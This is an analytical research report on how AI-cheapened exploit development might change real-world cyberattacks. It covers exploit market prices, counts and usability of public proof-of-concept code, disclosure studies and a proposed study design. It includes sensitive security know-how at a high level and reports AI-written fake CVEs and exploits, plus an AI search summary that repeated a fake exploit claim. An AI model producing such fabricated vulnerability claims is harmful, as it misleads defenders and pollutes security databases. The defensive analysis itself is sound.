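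Attackers had already chosen to exploit the 374 vulnerabilities, but most flaws are never exploited. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, less than 0.75% of all published CVEs. The paper also cites the security firm Kenna, which found that only 6% of exploited vulnerabilities were ever used against more than one in 100 organisations.

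The number of exploits an AI can write is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks it will cause. An AI could write exploits for 100 randomly chosen flaws without adding a large wave of attacks, while a single exploit for the right flaw could add millions of attacks. An average over many vulnerabilities hides this difference. But attacks may be concentrated on a few flaws partly because exploits are expensive. If so, the concentration could weaken as exploits get cheaper.

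### Prices on a Russian exploit market

Criminals also buy exploits from each other, and the prices show what fixed costs used to be. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) describes a Russian forum that admitted only people with a reputation among hackers, so building a credible false identity and getting in took about six months. The records run from 2010 to 2017 and cover 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, sold in 38 packages.

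Packages of exploits sold on their own cost between $100 and $8,000, with a median of $3,000. Exploit kits, which are rented web servers that try several exploits on each visitor, were cheaper, with a median price of $400 for three weeks. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) found similar prices on other underground forums, with most below $2,000 and none above $8,000.

Under the market's rules, publication also affects what a seller can charge for an exploit. When a seller asked $3,000 for code that attacked a Windows flaw, the administrators blocked the sale because the code was already public or soon would be.

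Half of the new exploits came at least 175 days after the previous one for the same company's software, a slow pace that fits the idea of work-averse attackers. But the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first sale of an exploit for it shrank by roughly 30% a year.

Allodi then checked which exploits had appeared in Symantec's records of mass attacks. Exploits from more expensive packages were less likely to appear there. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) summarizes this as a rule of thumb that the odds of mass exploitation halve when the price doubles. Under this rule, an exploit with a 50% chance of mass use at $2,000 would have about a 67% chance at $1,000.

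This is the most direct evidence that cheaper exploits lead to more attacks, but it is only a correlation across 78 listings. Sellers may charge more for exploits that appeal to a few specialised buyers, in which case a lower price wouldn't make those exploits popular. And 66 of the 78 were in mass use anyway, so price could have made little difference.

The rule is also hard to apply to AI, because AI-written exploits can cost far less than anything on that market. Anyday's median was $25.42, and *FORGE* (2026) reports an average of $1.50 per vulnerability on applications generated for the test. Going from $2,000 to $25 means halving the price more than six times, and the last two halvings are below the price of the cheapest package Allodi found.

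### Added attacks, replaced attacks and no change

Cheaper exploits lead to more attacks when the price of the exploit was the only thing preventing them. For this to be true, there must be enough vulnerable targets to make each attempt worthwhile, no usable public exploit code, and attackers with spare time. A newly disclosed flaw in popular software can meet these conditions for a few days, as React2Shell did on its first evening.

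Cheaper exploits may keep adding attacks on obscure software for much longer than on widely used programs. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that fixed costs have pushed attackers towards widely used programs, and that AI makes the many small and poorly maintained ones worth attacking too. In its worked example, an exploit for a flaw found on only 0.5% of targets is worth $50, so it is unprofitable at a cost of $2,000 but profitable at $25. Each such program adds few victims, but there are thousands of them. I would be wary of using the past concentration of attacks to dismiss this possibility, since exploits cost more then.

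When attackers are already working at full capacity, a new exploit replaces an old one. An attacker who can make only 1,000 attempts will use whichever exploit earns more. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), which also uses invented costs, models a related limit on how many exploits an attacker can develop, so the attacker has to choose between vulnerabilities. Switching exploits can still increase harm. If an attacker switches from an exploit that works on 1.5% of targets to one that works on 2%, the same 1,000 attempts break into 20 machines instead of 15, an increase that a count of attacks would not show.

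Cheaper exploits lead to few or no extra attacks if attackers already have a good free one, if too few vulnerable machines are left, or if the difficulty lies in another part of the crime, such as turning a break-in into money. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (March 2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that ready-made scripts were plentiful and that technical skill mattered little to the business. Members were interested in AI, but their use of it was patchy and mostly ineffective. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found that on one fraud forum, discussions of carrying out a fraud or getting the money out hardly mentioned AI. The forum is limited evidence about software exploits, because fraud is a different crime and people may not discuss their best methods there.

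## Counting the exploits that are already public and usable

In the worked example, public exploit code removed about 82% of the attacks that the AI would have added. The overall effect depends on how many vulnerabilities have such code. Published counts range from about 4% to 26% of all vulnerabilities, and most of the code they count isn't a working exploit.

### Building the inventory

An inventory needs a sample of vulnerabilities, a list of places to search and a cut-off date. For each vulnerability, the researcher records the most useful thing that an attacker could have found in those places by that date:

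| Tier | What is public | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | An advisory or CVE record | Locate the flaw and write all the code |
| Patch visible | The fix as well, which shows where the flaw is | Write all the code |
| PoC | Code or instructions that trigger the flaw | Turn a crash or demonstration into something of use |
| Working exploit | Code that reliably gives control or something else of value | Adapt it to the target and run it |
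| Packaged tool | A ready-made module, as in Metasploit | Choose a target and settings |

React2Shell went from the second tier to the fifth in two days, so it helps to record the tier at several times, such as 2, 30 and 365 days after disclosure. Some flaws also belong in a higher tier than their public code suggests. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* points out that many attacks, such as SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input), need no exploit code. An attacker may need only a good description of such a flaw to use it.

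Most researchers sample from the CVE list. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* reports that about 95% of the vulnerabilities scanners found in companies' systems had a CVE. That is good coverage, but scanners mostly look for flaws someone has already catalogued.

The list is growing so fast that researchers need to sample it carefully. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability statistics, 57,883 CVEs came out in the first eight months of 2026, and part of the growth in recent years comes from more organisations being able to issue identifiers. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, put the year's total above 100,000 by mid-November. If the two counts are comparable, more than 40,000 arrived in about eleven weeks, and a random sample of 2026's CVEs would include many that are only weeks old and have had little time to attract an exploit. Researchers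 can avoid this by following every vulnerability for the same length of time and leaving out those too recent to complete it.

Some CVEs describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security company JFrog checked 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that 54 were AI-generated fakes. The fakes had reached the US government's database, and one had the maximum severity score. Fake flaws can't have working exploits, so counting them understates the share of real flaws that have public exploits.

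The search can miss exploits because their authors often leave out the CVE number. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 platforms, and only 18.5% included a CVE number. More than half of the reports came from two bug trackers, Red Hat's and PHP's, so many may concern ordinary bugs that never needed one. Old exploits also disappear. The US database still has 11,222 links to SecurityFocus, an archive that has closed down. Saving copies of the exploits found would make it easier to repeat the count later.

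Exploit dates are often missing too. For *Expected Exploitability* (2021), Suciu, Nelson and colleagues gathered 32,093 vulnerabilities with known functional exploits, but could date the exploit for only about 10% of them. A CVE's publication date is also a poor proxy for when a flaw was disclosed. For example, one PoC in Dang and colleagues' collection came out three months before the CVE for the same flaw. Suciu and colleagues instead used the date of the earliest public write-up.

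Counting exploits instead of vulnerabilities inflates the total. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) lists 236 public exploits for React2Shell alone by the end of 2025. In Dang and colleagues' data, about half of the vulnerabilities with any PoC had more than one. The tier scheme avoids this by counting each vulnerability once, at its highest tier.

An inventory of public code also leaves out exploits that attackers keep private, so attackers may be able to exploit a flaw even when no public exploit exists. According to Condon and colleagues, a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups were known to have used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

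### How many vulnerabilities have public exploits, and how soon

*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers all the CVEs published since two common exploit repositories became available. Of 75,807 vulnerabilities, 3,164 (4.2%) had a public exploit by the end of the six-year study. The odds of having one varied greatly with the type of flaw but rose only slightly with the severity score.

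For the vulnerabilities that got an exploit, the median time to publication was 2 days and the mean was 91. The mean is much higher because a few exploits arrive very late. Suppose nine exploits appear 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 12, 100 and 700 days after disclosure. The median is 2 days and the mean is 819/9 = 91 days, even though seven of the nine exploits were out within 12 days.

The median matters more for the baseline. About half of the exploits that appeared were public within two days. Roughly 98% of the flaws without an exploit by then still had none when the study ended. An attacker who waits for free code will therefore usually get it almost immediately or not at all.

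In Kenna Security data analysed by the Cyentia Institute, 6.5% of the CVEs published from 2017 to 2020 had exploit code. An earlier report in their series put the share at 22.4% for CVEs from 1999 to 2017. The older flaws had had more time to attract exploits, and the newer period began just as many more organisations became able to issue CVEs, which produced many more records without a matching rise in exploits.

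More recent counts are higher again:

| Source | Vulnerabilities | What counts as an exploit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | 75,807 over six years | Code in two repositories | 4.2% |
| Kenna Security | 59,695 from 2017–2020 | PoC or working code | 6.5% |
| Dang and colleagues | 234,982 up to July 2024 | A PoC report on any of 13 platforms | 21.1% |
| Condon and colleagues | 40,085 with 2025 identifiers | PoC code or published exploit details | 26% |

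Much of this difference probably comes from how widely each group searched and what it counted as an exploit. Condon and colleagues drew on more than 500 sources and included written details as well as code. But some of the increase is real. The number of vulnerabilities with an exploit in the same year rose 16.5% from 2024 to 2025, a rise they attribute largely to PoCs written with AI, many of them poor.

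Far fewer vulnerabilities have a fully developed exploit. Condon and colleagues call an exploit "weaponized" if it is full-featured and works repeatedly across different platforms and versions. Only 248 (0.6%) of the vulnerabilities from 2025 had a weaponized exploit. Of all the weaponized exploits that appeared that year, including those for older flaws, 70% were private or commercial. If the same was true of the 248, only about 74 had a public one, or 0.2% of the year's vulnerabilities. Many simpler PoCs are good enough for an attack, so the share with a usable public exploit lies between 0.2% and 26%, and narrowing that range requires running the code.

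*Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 PoCs and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 28,000. The count can't be converted into a share of 2026's CVEs because it includes exploits for older flaws and many exploits for the same flaw.

### How much of the public code works

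Dang and colleagues first measured how complete the PoC reports were. They looked for nine components, including the author, the software version, the steps that trigger the flaw and a way to tell that they worked. The average report had about 70% of these components. Nearly all had a title, but only 58% gave the steps, and fewer than 1% described how to tell that they worked.

This kind of completeness is a poor measure of usefulness to an attacker. Metasploit, for example, scored below average (62%) because its ready-made modules contain no written steps.

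The reproduction test is more informative. Dang and colleagues randomly chose 150 vulnerabilities with PoC reports, covering 32 types of flaw and the years 2003 to 2024. Two groups of security researchers each tried to trigger all 150, at first using only the reports. When that failed, they could use their own knowledge and other tools, including AI chat models.

| What it took to trigger the flaw | Vulnerabilities |
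|---|---|
| The PoC reports alone | 42 |
| Combining reports from several sources | 27 |
| An AI model filling in missing details | 37 |
| An AI model diagnosing errors | 9 |
| An AI model rewriting the PoC for a newer system | 3 |
| Nothing worked | 32 |

So 28% of the PoCs worked as published and 79% worked eventually. PoCs that ran as code worked much more often than those that gave steps for a person to follow. Of the 83 that ran as code, 34 worked as published, or 41% (the paper prints 51%), and all but 4 worked eventually. Of the 67 that gave steps, only 8 worked as published, and 28 never worked.

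The paper explains only 71 of the 108 initial failures, 47 of which were due to incomplete reports. Of the 32 final failures, 22 were due to the test environment. In several of these, the vulnerable version was no longer available, or the software was closed-source and the researchers couldn't install it. Another 8 failed because the reports lacked essential information, and 2 had no identifiable cause.

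An attacker would have less trouble with the environment, because the victim is already running the vulnerable software. The final failure rate probably understates how useful public PoCs are to attackers. But the researchers only had to trigger each flaw, so the 79% doesn't measure the share of working exploits.

The table also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. AI models helped with 49 of the 76 vulnerabilities that the researchers rescued. Without those 49, the success rate would have been 46% instead of 79%. The researchers might have rescued some of the 49 without AI, given more time and effort, but the study had no comparison group to test this. Still, the stock of usable exploits is probably smaller in a baseline without AI than in one that includes current models.

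### Malicious and fake exploits

Some public PoCs attack the person who runs them. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) presents a tool for detecting these and applies it to 20,433 GitHub repositories with PoCs for CVEs from 2016 to 2024. About 2.5% of the repositories, or roughly 500, were likely malicious. That is too few to change the overall count much, but they add a risk for beginners, who are the least able to tell which code is safe.

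Worthless code is much more common. VulnCheck used to accept about 51% of the GitHub exploits it reviewed, but Peterson reports that the share fell to about 45% in 2026. Most of the rejected repositories were empty placeholders, summaries or scripts that only checked whether a system was vulnerable, and AI had written many of them. The next largest group was AI-written code that looked like an exploit but didn't exploit anything.

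Condon and colleagues describe one such fake, a repository presented as an exploit for a TP-Link router. Its CVE number belongs to a flaw in the Linux kernel, and the Exploit-DB entry it cited doesn't exist. Google's AI-generated search summary then repeated the claim and cited the repository as its source. In another case, a supposed exploit for the Redis database had 321 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, although its key functions only printed messages.

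Peterson thinks fake PoCs fool few people, because most get few stars. Automated systems may be easier to fool. Many commercial security products import GitHub PoCs without checking them, so a researcher who builds an inventory from such a product will also count the fakes.

### Why people publish exploits, or don't

The supply of public exploits depends on what a fairly small group of people choose to release. In *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 proof-of-concept (PoC) developers from five continents, who disagreed on what counts as a PoC. For some, a crash was enough, while one accepted only automated code that anyone could run with the same result.

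Their reasons for writing PoCs included enjoying technical mastery, proving that they understood a flaw, getting it fixed and advancing their careers. Whether they published often depended on how the vendor behaved. One reported a flaw to Microsoft, felt ignored and put the code online, and a patch arrived three days later. Others publish only after system owners have had months to install a patch. One holds back fully developed exploits for a year or two. Choices like this produce the very late exploits in Householder and colleagues' data.

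Some exploit code is never published. One developer rarely shares real exploit code, even with vendors, because acquaintances' exploits had leaked online. Another used to sell proof-of-concept exploits. A third stopped sharing code after attackers obtained a full exploit and used it against several organisations.

Sixteen volunteers can't show how common each choice is, but their decisions show that a flaw may lack a public exploit because the people who could write one chose not to release it. An inventory of public exploits is therefore limited evidence of how hard flaws are to exploit. The baseline can also change for reasons unrelated to technical ability, such as vendors responding faster to reports.

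### Predicting which flaws will get a functional exploit

An inventory covers only the exploits public on one date, but a model released today will also be useful against flaws whose exploits haven't appeared yet. Suciu and colleagues created a method called Expected Exploitability, which estimates the probability that someone will develop a functional exploit for a given flaw and updates that estimate as new information comes out. They define a functional exploit as one that achieves the flaw's full security impact, a definition that roughly matches the working-exploit tier.

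The existence of a PoC was a poor predictor of a functional exploit, because so many PoCs only crash the program. The contents of the PoC are more useful. The method parses the code and measures features such as its length, the number of paths through it and the outside functions it calls. If it takes complicated code just to trigger a flaw, a full exploit will probably be complicated too. Some words in the code are also informative, such as a variable named "shellcode", which suggests that whoever wrote it had got well beyond a crash. A machine-learning program combines these features with the text of write-ups and database records to find the patterns that preceded functional exploits.

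Suciu and colleagues tested the new method on 103,137 vulnerabilities. One month after disclosure, 86% of those it marked as likely to get a functional exploit did get one, compared with 49% for the best existing method. The new method came close to its best performance within ten days.

The training data have a bias that the method can only partly correct. A flaw with no known exploit may have a secret one, or may get one later, so some flaws are wrongly marked "not exploited". These errors aren't random, since a company that sells only Windows security software won't record Linux exploits. In tests, the predictions got only slightly worse when evidence of about 20% of exploits was missing.

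Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of exploits for an inventory. If 50 flaws each have a 10% chance of a functional exploit, about five should get one. But the method predicts whether an exploit will exist, not whether it will be public. It was also trained on flaws disclosed between 1999 and 2020, when people wrote the exploits. Anyday Security's test showed that AI models can now build exploits that nobody has published, so predictions based on that period are probably too low.

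### What happens if every PoC counts as a working exploit

Suppose an inventory of 1,000 vulnerabilities lists public code for 260. Testers try the code for 100 of these, chosen at random, and it works as an exploit for 12. That suggests about 31 of the 260 have working exploits, but the sample is small, so the true number could easily be as low as 18 or as high as 52. Assume the true number is 30.

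An AI model then builds working exploits for 200 of the 1,000 vulnerabilities. Of these, 80 had no public code, 100 had only a PoC and 20 already had a working exploit. A skilled attacker would need 40 hours to write an exploit from nothing and 15 hours to turn a PoC into one, while the AI takes almost no time. What the AI adds depends on how the inventory treats the PoCs:

| Treatment of PoCs | New working exploits | Hours saved |
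|---|---|---|
| Every PoC counts as a working exploit | 80 | 3,200 |
| PoCs count for nothing | 180 | 7,200 |
| PoCs count as a head start | 180 | 4,700 |

Counting every PoC as a working exploit makes the existing stock look almost nine times its actual size and removes 100 of the AI's 180 new exploits from the result. Ignoring PoCs is also a mistake, because it credits the AI with work that the PoCs' authors had already done. To get the third row right, testers need to record how many of the PoCs in their sample they turn into working exploits and how long each one takes.

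## Estimating what publishing an exploit does to attacks

An inventory shows how many flaws have usable public code, but not how many attacks that code caused. Attackers were trying to exploit React2Shell within hours of its disclosure, before anyone had posted working code, so some of the later attacks would probably have happened without that code. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so researchers estimate the effect of publication from similar flaws or the same flaw at an earlier date.

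Estimates of the effect range from about a tenth of an attack per machine per day to fifteen times the activity. Much of this spread arises because some researchers study the disclosure of a flaw, some study the release of a patch, and only a few study the release of exploit code.

### Disclosure and patches on 14 decoy machines

Arora and colleagues, whose cost model appeared earlier, also counted real attacks. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, which makes attacks easy to tell from ordinary traffic. The decoys ran Windows, Linux, Solaris and OpenBSD and recorded everything they received during nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. The team picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and searched the recordings for their signatures, the patterns that identify an attempt to exploit each one. Attackers had tried to exploit only 44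 of them.

The events in this study are disclosure and the release of a patch. At any time a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or patched. The team estimated the effects in three ways, in attacks per host per day:

| Method | Effect of disclosing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a public flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of means | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Regression with vulnerability fixed effects | +0.11 | +0.17 |
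| Regression that also includes time since disclosure and patch | Increase | About −31 |

The comparison of means takes the change in attacks when a flaw became public and subtracts the change over the same period for flaws that stayed secret. The regression uses fixed effects, which give each flaw its own normal level of attack, so only changes within the same flaw count. It also adjusts for the period and the decoy's location. With these adjustments, the estimated effect of disclosure fell by about 85%.

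The patch effect changed sign twice. Either sign is plausible, since a patch helps attackers as well as defenders. But the estimate of −31 is hard to believe when the simpler methods gave a whole effect below half an attack per day. With only 44 attacked flaws, a few heavily attacked ones can determine the result. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch came out at the same time, and 40 days after when it didn't, which fits the idea that attackers learn from patches.

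None of these numbers measures the effect of releasing an exploit. Arora and colleagues collected data on exploit code but did not include its release in any of their regressions. Some of the mailing-list posts they counted as disclosures contained code and others only described the flaw, so the 0.11 is an average over both.

Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) found a far larger figure for disclosure when they studied 18 zero-days in records from 11 million computers. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports their finding that the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. That is the most extreme case, and it starts from a very low baseline. An attacker who keeps a zero-day for a few chosen victims produces very few attacks, so almost any wider use multiplies them by a large factor.

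### Full and limited disclosure at 960 firms

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared two ways of making a flaw public. In full disclosure, the finder tells everyone at once. In limited disclosure, the finder first tells the vendor or security companies so they can prepare a fix. The event studied is therefore the manner of disclosure rather than the publication of an exploit, which full disclosure may or may not include.

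The data were 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack. Bhattacharya's seminar notes on the paper describe three models. One fits a curve to the number of firms attacked over time. A Cox model estimates the risk that a firm not yet attacked will be attacked on a given day, and a Poisson model estimates the number of attacks.

Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and to more firms. It didn't change the total number of attacks, because they also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), an earlier analysis of 960 clients of a security company, found slightly more firms attacked and slightly fewer attacks overall.

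Full disclosure can increase harm without increasing the total number of attacks, because attacks that come sooner find more targets still vulnerable. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts however a flaw is disclosed. After limited disclosure they make 100 a week for ten weeks, and after full disclosure 200 a week for five. If 10% of targets are vulnerable in the first week and the share falls by one percentage point each week, limited disclosure leads to 55 break-ins and full disclosure to 80. If full disclosure also makes owners patch twice as fast, it leads to 60 break-ins.

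The result depends heavily on how defenders respond. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra argue that attacks ended sooner because full disclosure sped up countermeasures, which made the attacks less effective. They inferred this from the attackers' behaviour, but attackers might also have stopped sooner because they had already tried most of the targets they could reach.

People also don't choose how to disclose at random. One exploit developer interviewed by Al Alsadi and colleagues put code online because Microsoft seemed to be ignoring the report. If full disclosure is more common for products with unresponsive vendors, those products might have drawn earlier attacks even without it.

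Mitra and Ransbotham found a stronger effect in periods with more vulnerability reports. They suggest that attackers may prefer these periods because security staff are busier. If that still holds, publication could matter more in 2026, which had more than 100,000 new CVEs by mid-November, than in 2006 and 2007, when the alerts were recorded.

### The factor of 15

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) comes closer to measuring the effect of exploit code itself. It drew on attack data from several sources, including Fortinet, a security company whose devices monitor many corporate networks. Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as those without, across six times as many organisations, or about 2.5 times as much activity per affected organisation. For flaws that let an attacker run code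 remotely, total activity was nearly 30 times as high when code was public.

The 15 leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited. Adding those back changes the comparison:

| | Public code | No public code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all CVEs | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Exploited CVEs, as a share of all CVEs | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Chance that a CVE was exploited | 20% | 2.6% |
| Activity per exploited CVE | 15 | 1 |
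| Activity per CVE, exploited or not | 3 | 0.026 |

A flaw with public exploit code was about eight times as likely to be exploited as one without, close to the factor of seven in Kenna Security's first volume. Across all flaws, exploited or not, the ratio of activity was about 117. The factors of 8, 15 and 117 all come from the same data, so anyone who quotes one needs to say which flaws it covers.

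Help Net Security reported that about two thirds of observed exploitations had no known public code. That is true if each exploited flaw counts once. If each flaw is weighted by its exploitation activity, the table's figures imply that about 89% of exploitation involved flaws with public code.

Kenna Security compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with those whose code came out afterwards. When the code came first, exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier, with a median of 90. An earlier volume put the shift at 47 days, based on the 473 exploited vulnerabilities described in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. Kenna Security explains that the gap between the two groups' exploitation timelines widens over time, so the shift is larger in a longer study.

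The 98 days also depend on the starting point, which is the release of the patch. Suppose attackers begin exploiting two flaws 120 days after disclosure, and one vendor releases its patch on the day of disclosure while the other takes 90 days. Measured from the patch, attacks on the first flaw start after 120 days and attacks on the second after 30, although attackers moved no faster. A late patch also leaves more time for someone to publish exploit code before it. Slow patching could therefore account for some of the 98 days.

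### Why 15 is not the effect of publishing code

Attractive flaws draw both code and attacks. This is confounding, in which a third factor raises two quantities and makes one look like the cause of the other. In the following invented example, public code has no effect at all:

| | Attacks on each flaw | Flaws with code | Flaws without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular software | 1,000 | 80 | 20 |
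| Obscure software | 10 | 80 | 820 |
| Average attacks per flaw | | 505 | 34 |

The flaws with published exploit code have 15 times as many attacks as the rest only because researchers wrote exploits for most of the popular software and little of the obscure software.

There is some evidence of this kind of selection among criminals too. Allodi found that exploits that drew more interest on the Russian market were more likely to be in mass use. Attackers exploited 93% of the critical vulnerabilities traded there, compared with 62% of the others.

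Public exploit code also makes attacks easier to detect. Security companies can use it to write signatures, while attacks on a flaw without a signature may go unrecorded. If sensors caught 60% of attacks on flaws with public code and 6% of attacks on other flaws, they would record ten times as many attacks on the first group even if both groups were attacked equally often.

Kenna Security tested whether earlier detection explained the shift by looking at what happened when a signature came into use. If attacks had already been going on unseen, it expected detections to spike. For 17% of the flaws, at least one organisation detected an attack on the signature's first day, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all recorded activity. Signatures also arrived later when exploit code came out before the patch. Kenna Security concluded that earlier detection was not the explanation.

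That conclusion seems too strong. A network sensor records attacks as they arrive, so attacks that were already going on would appear as a steady flow from the first day, with no spike. If they were spread evenly over two years, each day would account for about 0.14% of them, which is consistent with what Kenna Security saw. The signature-timing comparison also covers only flaws with public code, whereas the factor of 15 compares flaws with code to flaws without it, which may have had worse signatures or none.

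Attacks can also prompt publication. A researcher who captures an exploit in use may publish a version so that others can test their systems, and heavy attacks give more people a reason to write one. Some of these attacks would have continued without the public code.

Another bias lowers the ratio of 15. Some flaws need no exploit code, and attacks on them raise the activity in the group without code. This may be why the ratio doubled when Kenna Security looked only at flaws that allow remote code execution. On balance, I still expect the true effect to be well below 15.

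Kenna Security's first volume reports a more useful estimate, a fivefold rise in detections when exploit code came out. It compares the same flaws before and after a release, which removes permanent differences between popular and obscure software. But a new signature, a patch or news coverage that arrived at the same time could also have raised detections, so the fivefold figure may still overstate the effect of publishing the exploit.

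### Attacks that came before the public exploit

Recorded traffic can reveal attacks that nobody recognised at the time. *The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023) used DScope, an internet telescope (a system that records unsolicited traffic). DScope ran on about 300 rented Amazon servers at any time, replacing each after roughly ten minutes with another at a new address. It covered 5 million addresses between March 2021 and March 2023. The servers accepted connections and recorded whatever the other side sent first, but never answered.

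Pauley and colleagues then applied Cisco's detection rules to the whole recording, so that attacks counted even if they arrived before the rule existed. They manually checked the matches from before each rule's release and dropped any vulnerability whose rule also caught harmless traffic. This left about 146,000 attempts to exploit 63 vulnerabilities published during the study.

A public exploit existed before the first recorded attack for only 39% of the vulnerabilities, but 95% of the individual attempts came after a public exploit was available. The figures can differ this much because a few early attackers determine the date of the first attack, while most attempts come later.

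The 39% is good evidence that some attackers don't wait for public code. It may overstate their skill, because a few of the early matches came from people attacking other software with methods that happened to fit the new flaw. The 95% is much weaker evidence of causation than it seems. If a flaw drew ten attacks a day for 500 days and code appeared on day 25, then 95% of the attacks would follow the code even if it had no effect.

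DScope also could detect only exploits contained in the first message of a connection, and only attacks aimed at Amazon addresses. The study included only flaws that somebody had attacked, so its 63 flaws can't show how often publishing exploit code leads to no attacks.

### What CrowdStrike's 91% counts

In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that attackers had exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public PoCs within 48 hours. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) puts the fastest case at 35 minutes. Read literally, the 91% figure would mean that almost every published PoC leads to attacks within two days.

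Other data make that reading very unlikely. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) followed about 103,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, about 4,700 of them had public exploit code and about 1,600 had been exploited. Even if every exploited vulnerability had public code, only about 35% of those with code would have been exploited at any point. In Kenna Security's older data, the share was 20%.

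CrowdStrike can see attacks that public catalogues miss, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large. The 91% is more likely to be a share of the flaws that CrowdStrike saw attackers exploit, and Lagonsin also refers to "most observed cases". Suppose 1,000 flaws have public code and attackers exploit 200 of them, 182 within 48 hours. Then 91% of the exploited flaws were exploited within two days, but only 18% of all the flaws with code were. A defender who already knows that attackers will use a flaw can use the 91% to judge how soon, but not to estimate the chance that publishing a PoC will cause an attack.

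CrowdStrike's individual cases are better evidence of cause than the percentage. A group linked to Belarus modified a public Linux exploit and used it against a Ukrainian government body within a day. Someone else made a small change to a tool for detecting a cPanel flaw, turning it into an exploit, and widespread attacks followed. In these cases investigators could recognise the public code in the attack, so the code clearly helped. They can't tell how long the same attackers would have needed without it, or whether they would have used another flaw.

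### More exploit code, but no clear rise in exploited flaws

Mosk mainly studies Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. That access changed the supply of public exploits. Mosk compared 13 organisations that had access with 26 large companies outside China that didn't yet have it. The comparison ends in May 2026, before Anthropic widened access.

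The Glasswing organisations disclosed at least two thirds more vulnerabilities, relative to the other companies. The share with public exploit code didn't change, so the number with code also rose by about two thirds. The number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

Mosk checked whether this was because the extra flaws looked harmless, but the average score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which gives each CVE a daily estimate of its chance of being exploited, hadn't changed. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return, which fits the work-averse attackers described earlier.

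The result is encouraging but imprecise. Mosk can rule out a doubling in the monthly number of exploited flaws, from 6.5 to 13, but not a moderate change. The data may therefore be compatible with exploitation rising in proportion to the amount of exploit code, which would have brought the number to about 11. The measure also counts only the flaws exploited, so it would miss an increase in attacks if attackers used the same number of flaws against many more machines.

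Attackers hadn't been using most of the extra flaws, and the flaws became public through an organised programme to find and fix them. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw in popular software could have a very different effect. Mosk's finding therefore gives reason to doubt that each additional exploit adds a fixed number of attacks, but it doesn't show that the next one will add none.

### Designing a better study

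A better study would start by defining the event as the first public release of an exploit that someone has run and confirmed to work. It would record disclosure, the patch, proofs of concept that only cause a crash, and packaged tools as separate events. GitHub and Metasploit keep histories of changes, so researchers can often tell precisely when code was released. They need the time as well as the date, because a release and an attack on the same day could have happened in either order.

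The dates need checking by hand, at least for a sample. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,756 vulnerabilities with a recorded exploitation date. For about two thirds of them, that date was only the date a catalogue listed the flaw. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates someone published an exploit. An error like that would make attacks seem to begin at publication, which is the effect the study is trying to measure.

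A CVE's publication date can't be used as the date of disclosure, since some exploits come out before the CVE. Suciu and colleagues estimated when each exploit first existed by taking the earliest date from hacking tools, malware archives and recorded attacks. That works for predicting whether an exploit will exist, but a study of how publication affects attacks has to record the exploit's release and the first attack separately.

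Next, the researchers would match each flaw that gets public code with several that have none at that moment. The matched flaws should have:

- similar software, with a similar number of machines exposed to the internet
- the same kind of access for a successful attacker
- the same time since disclosure, and the same patch status
- similar numbers of attacks and similar online attention in the preceding days

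All the data used for matching has to come from before the exploit's release. Matching on later attention, for example, would remove part of the effect, because publishing code attracts attention. If a matched flaw gets its own public exploit, it leaves the comparison group that day.

The main calculation would be an event study, which estimates the effect separately for each day before and after the release:

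*E[A(i,t)] = exp[α(i) + γ(g,t) + Σ β(k)·D(k,i,t) + θ·P(i,t)]*

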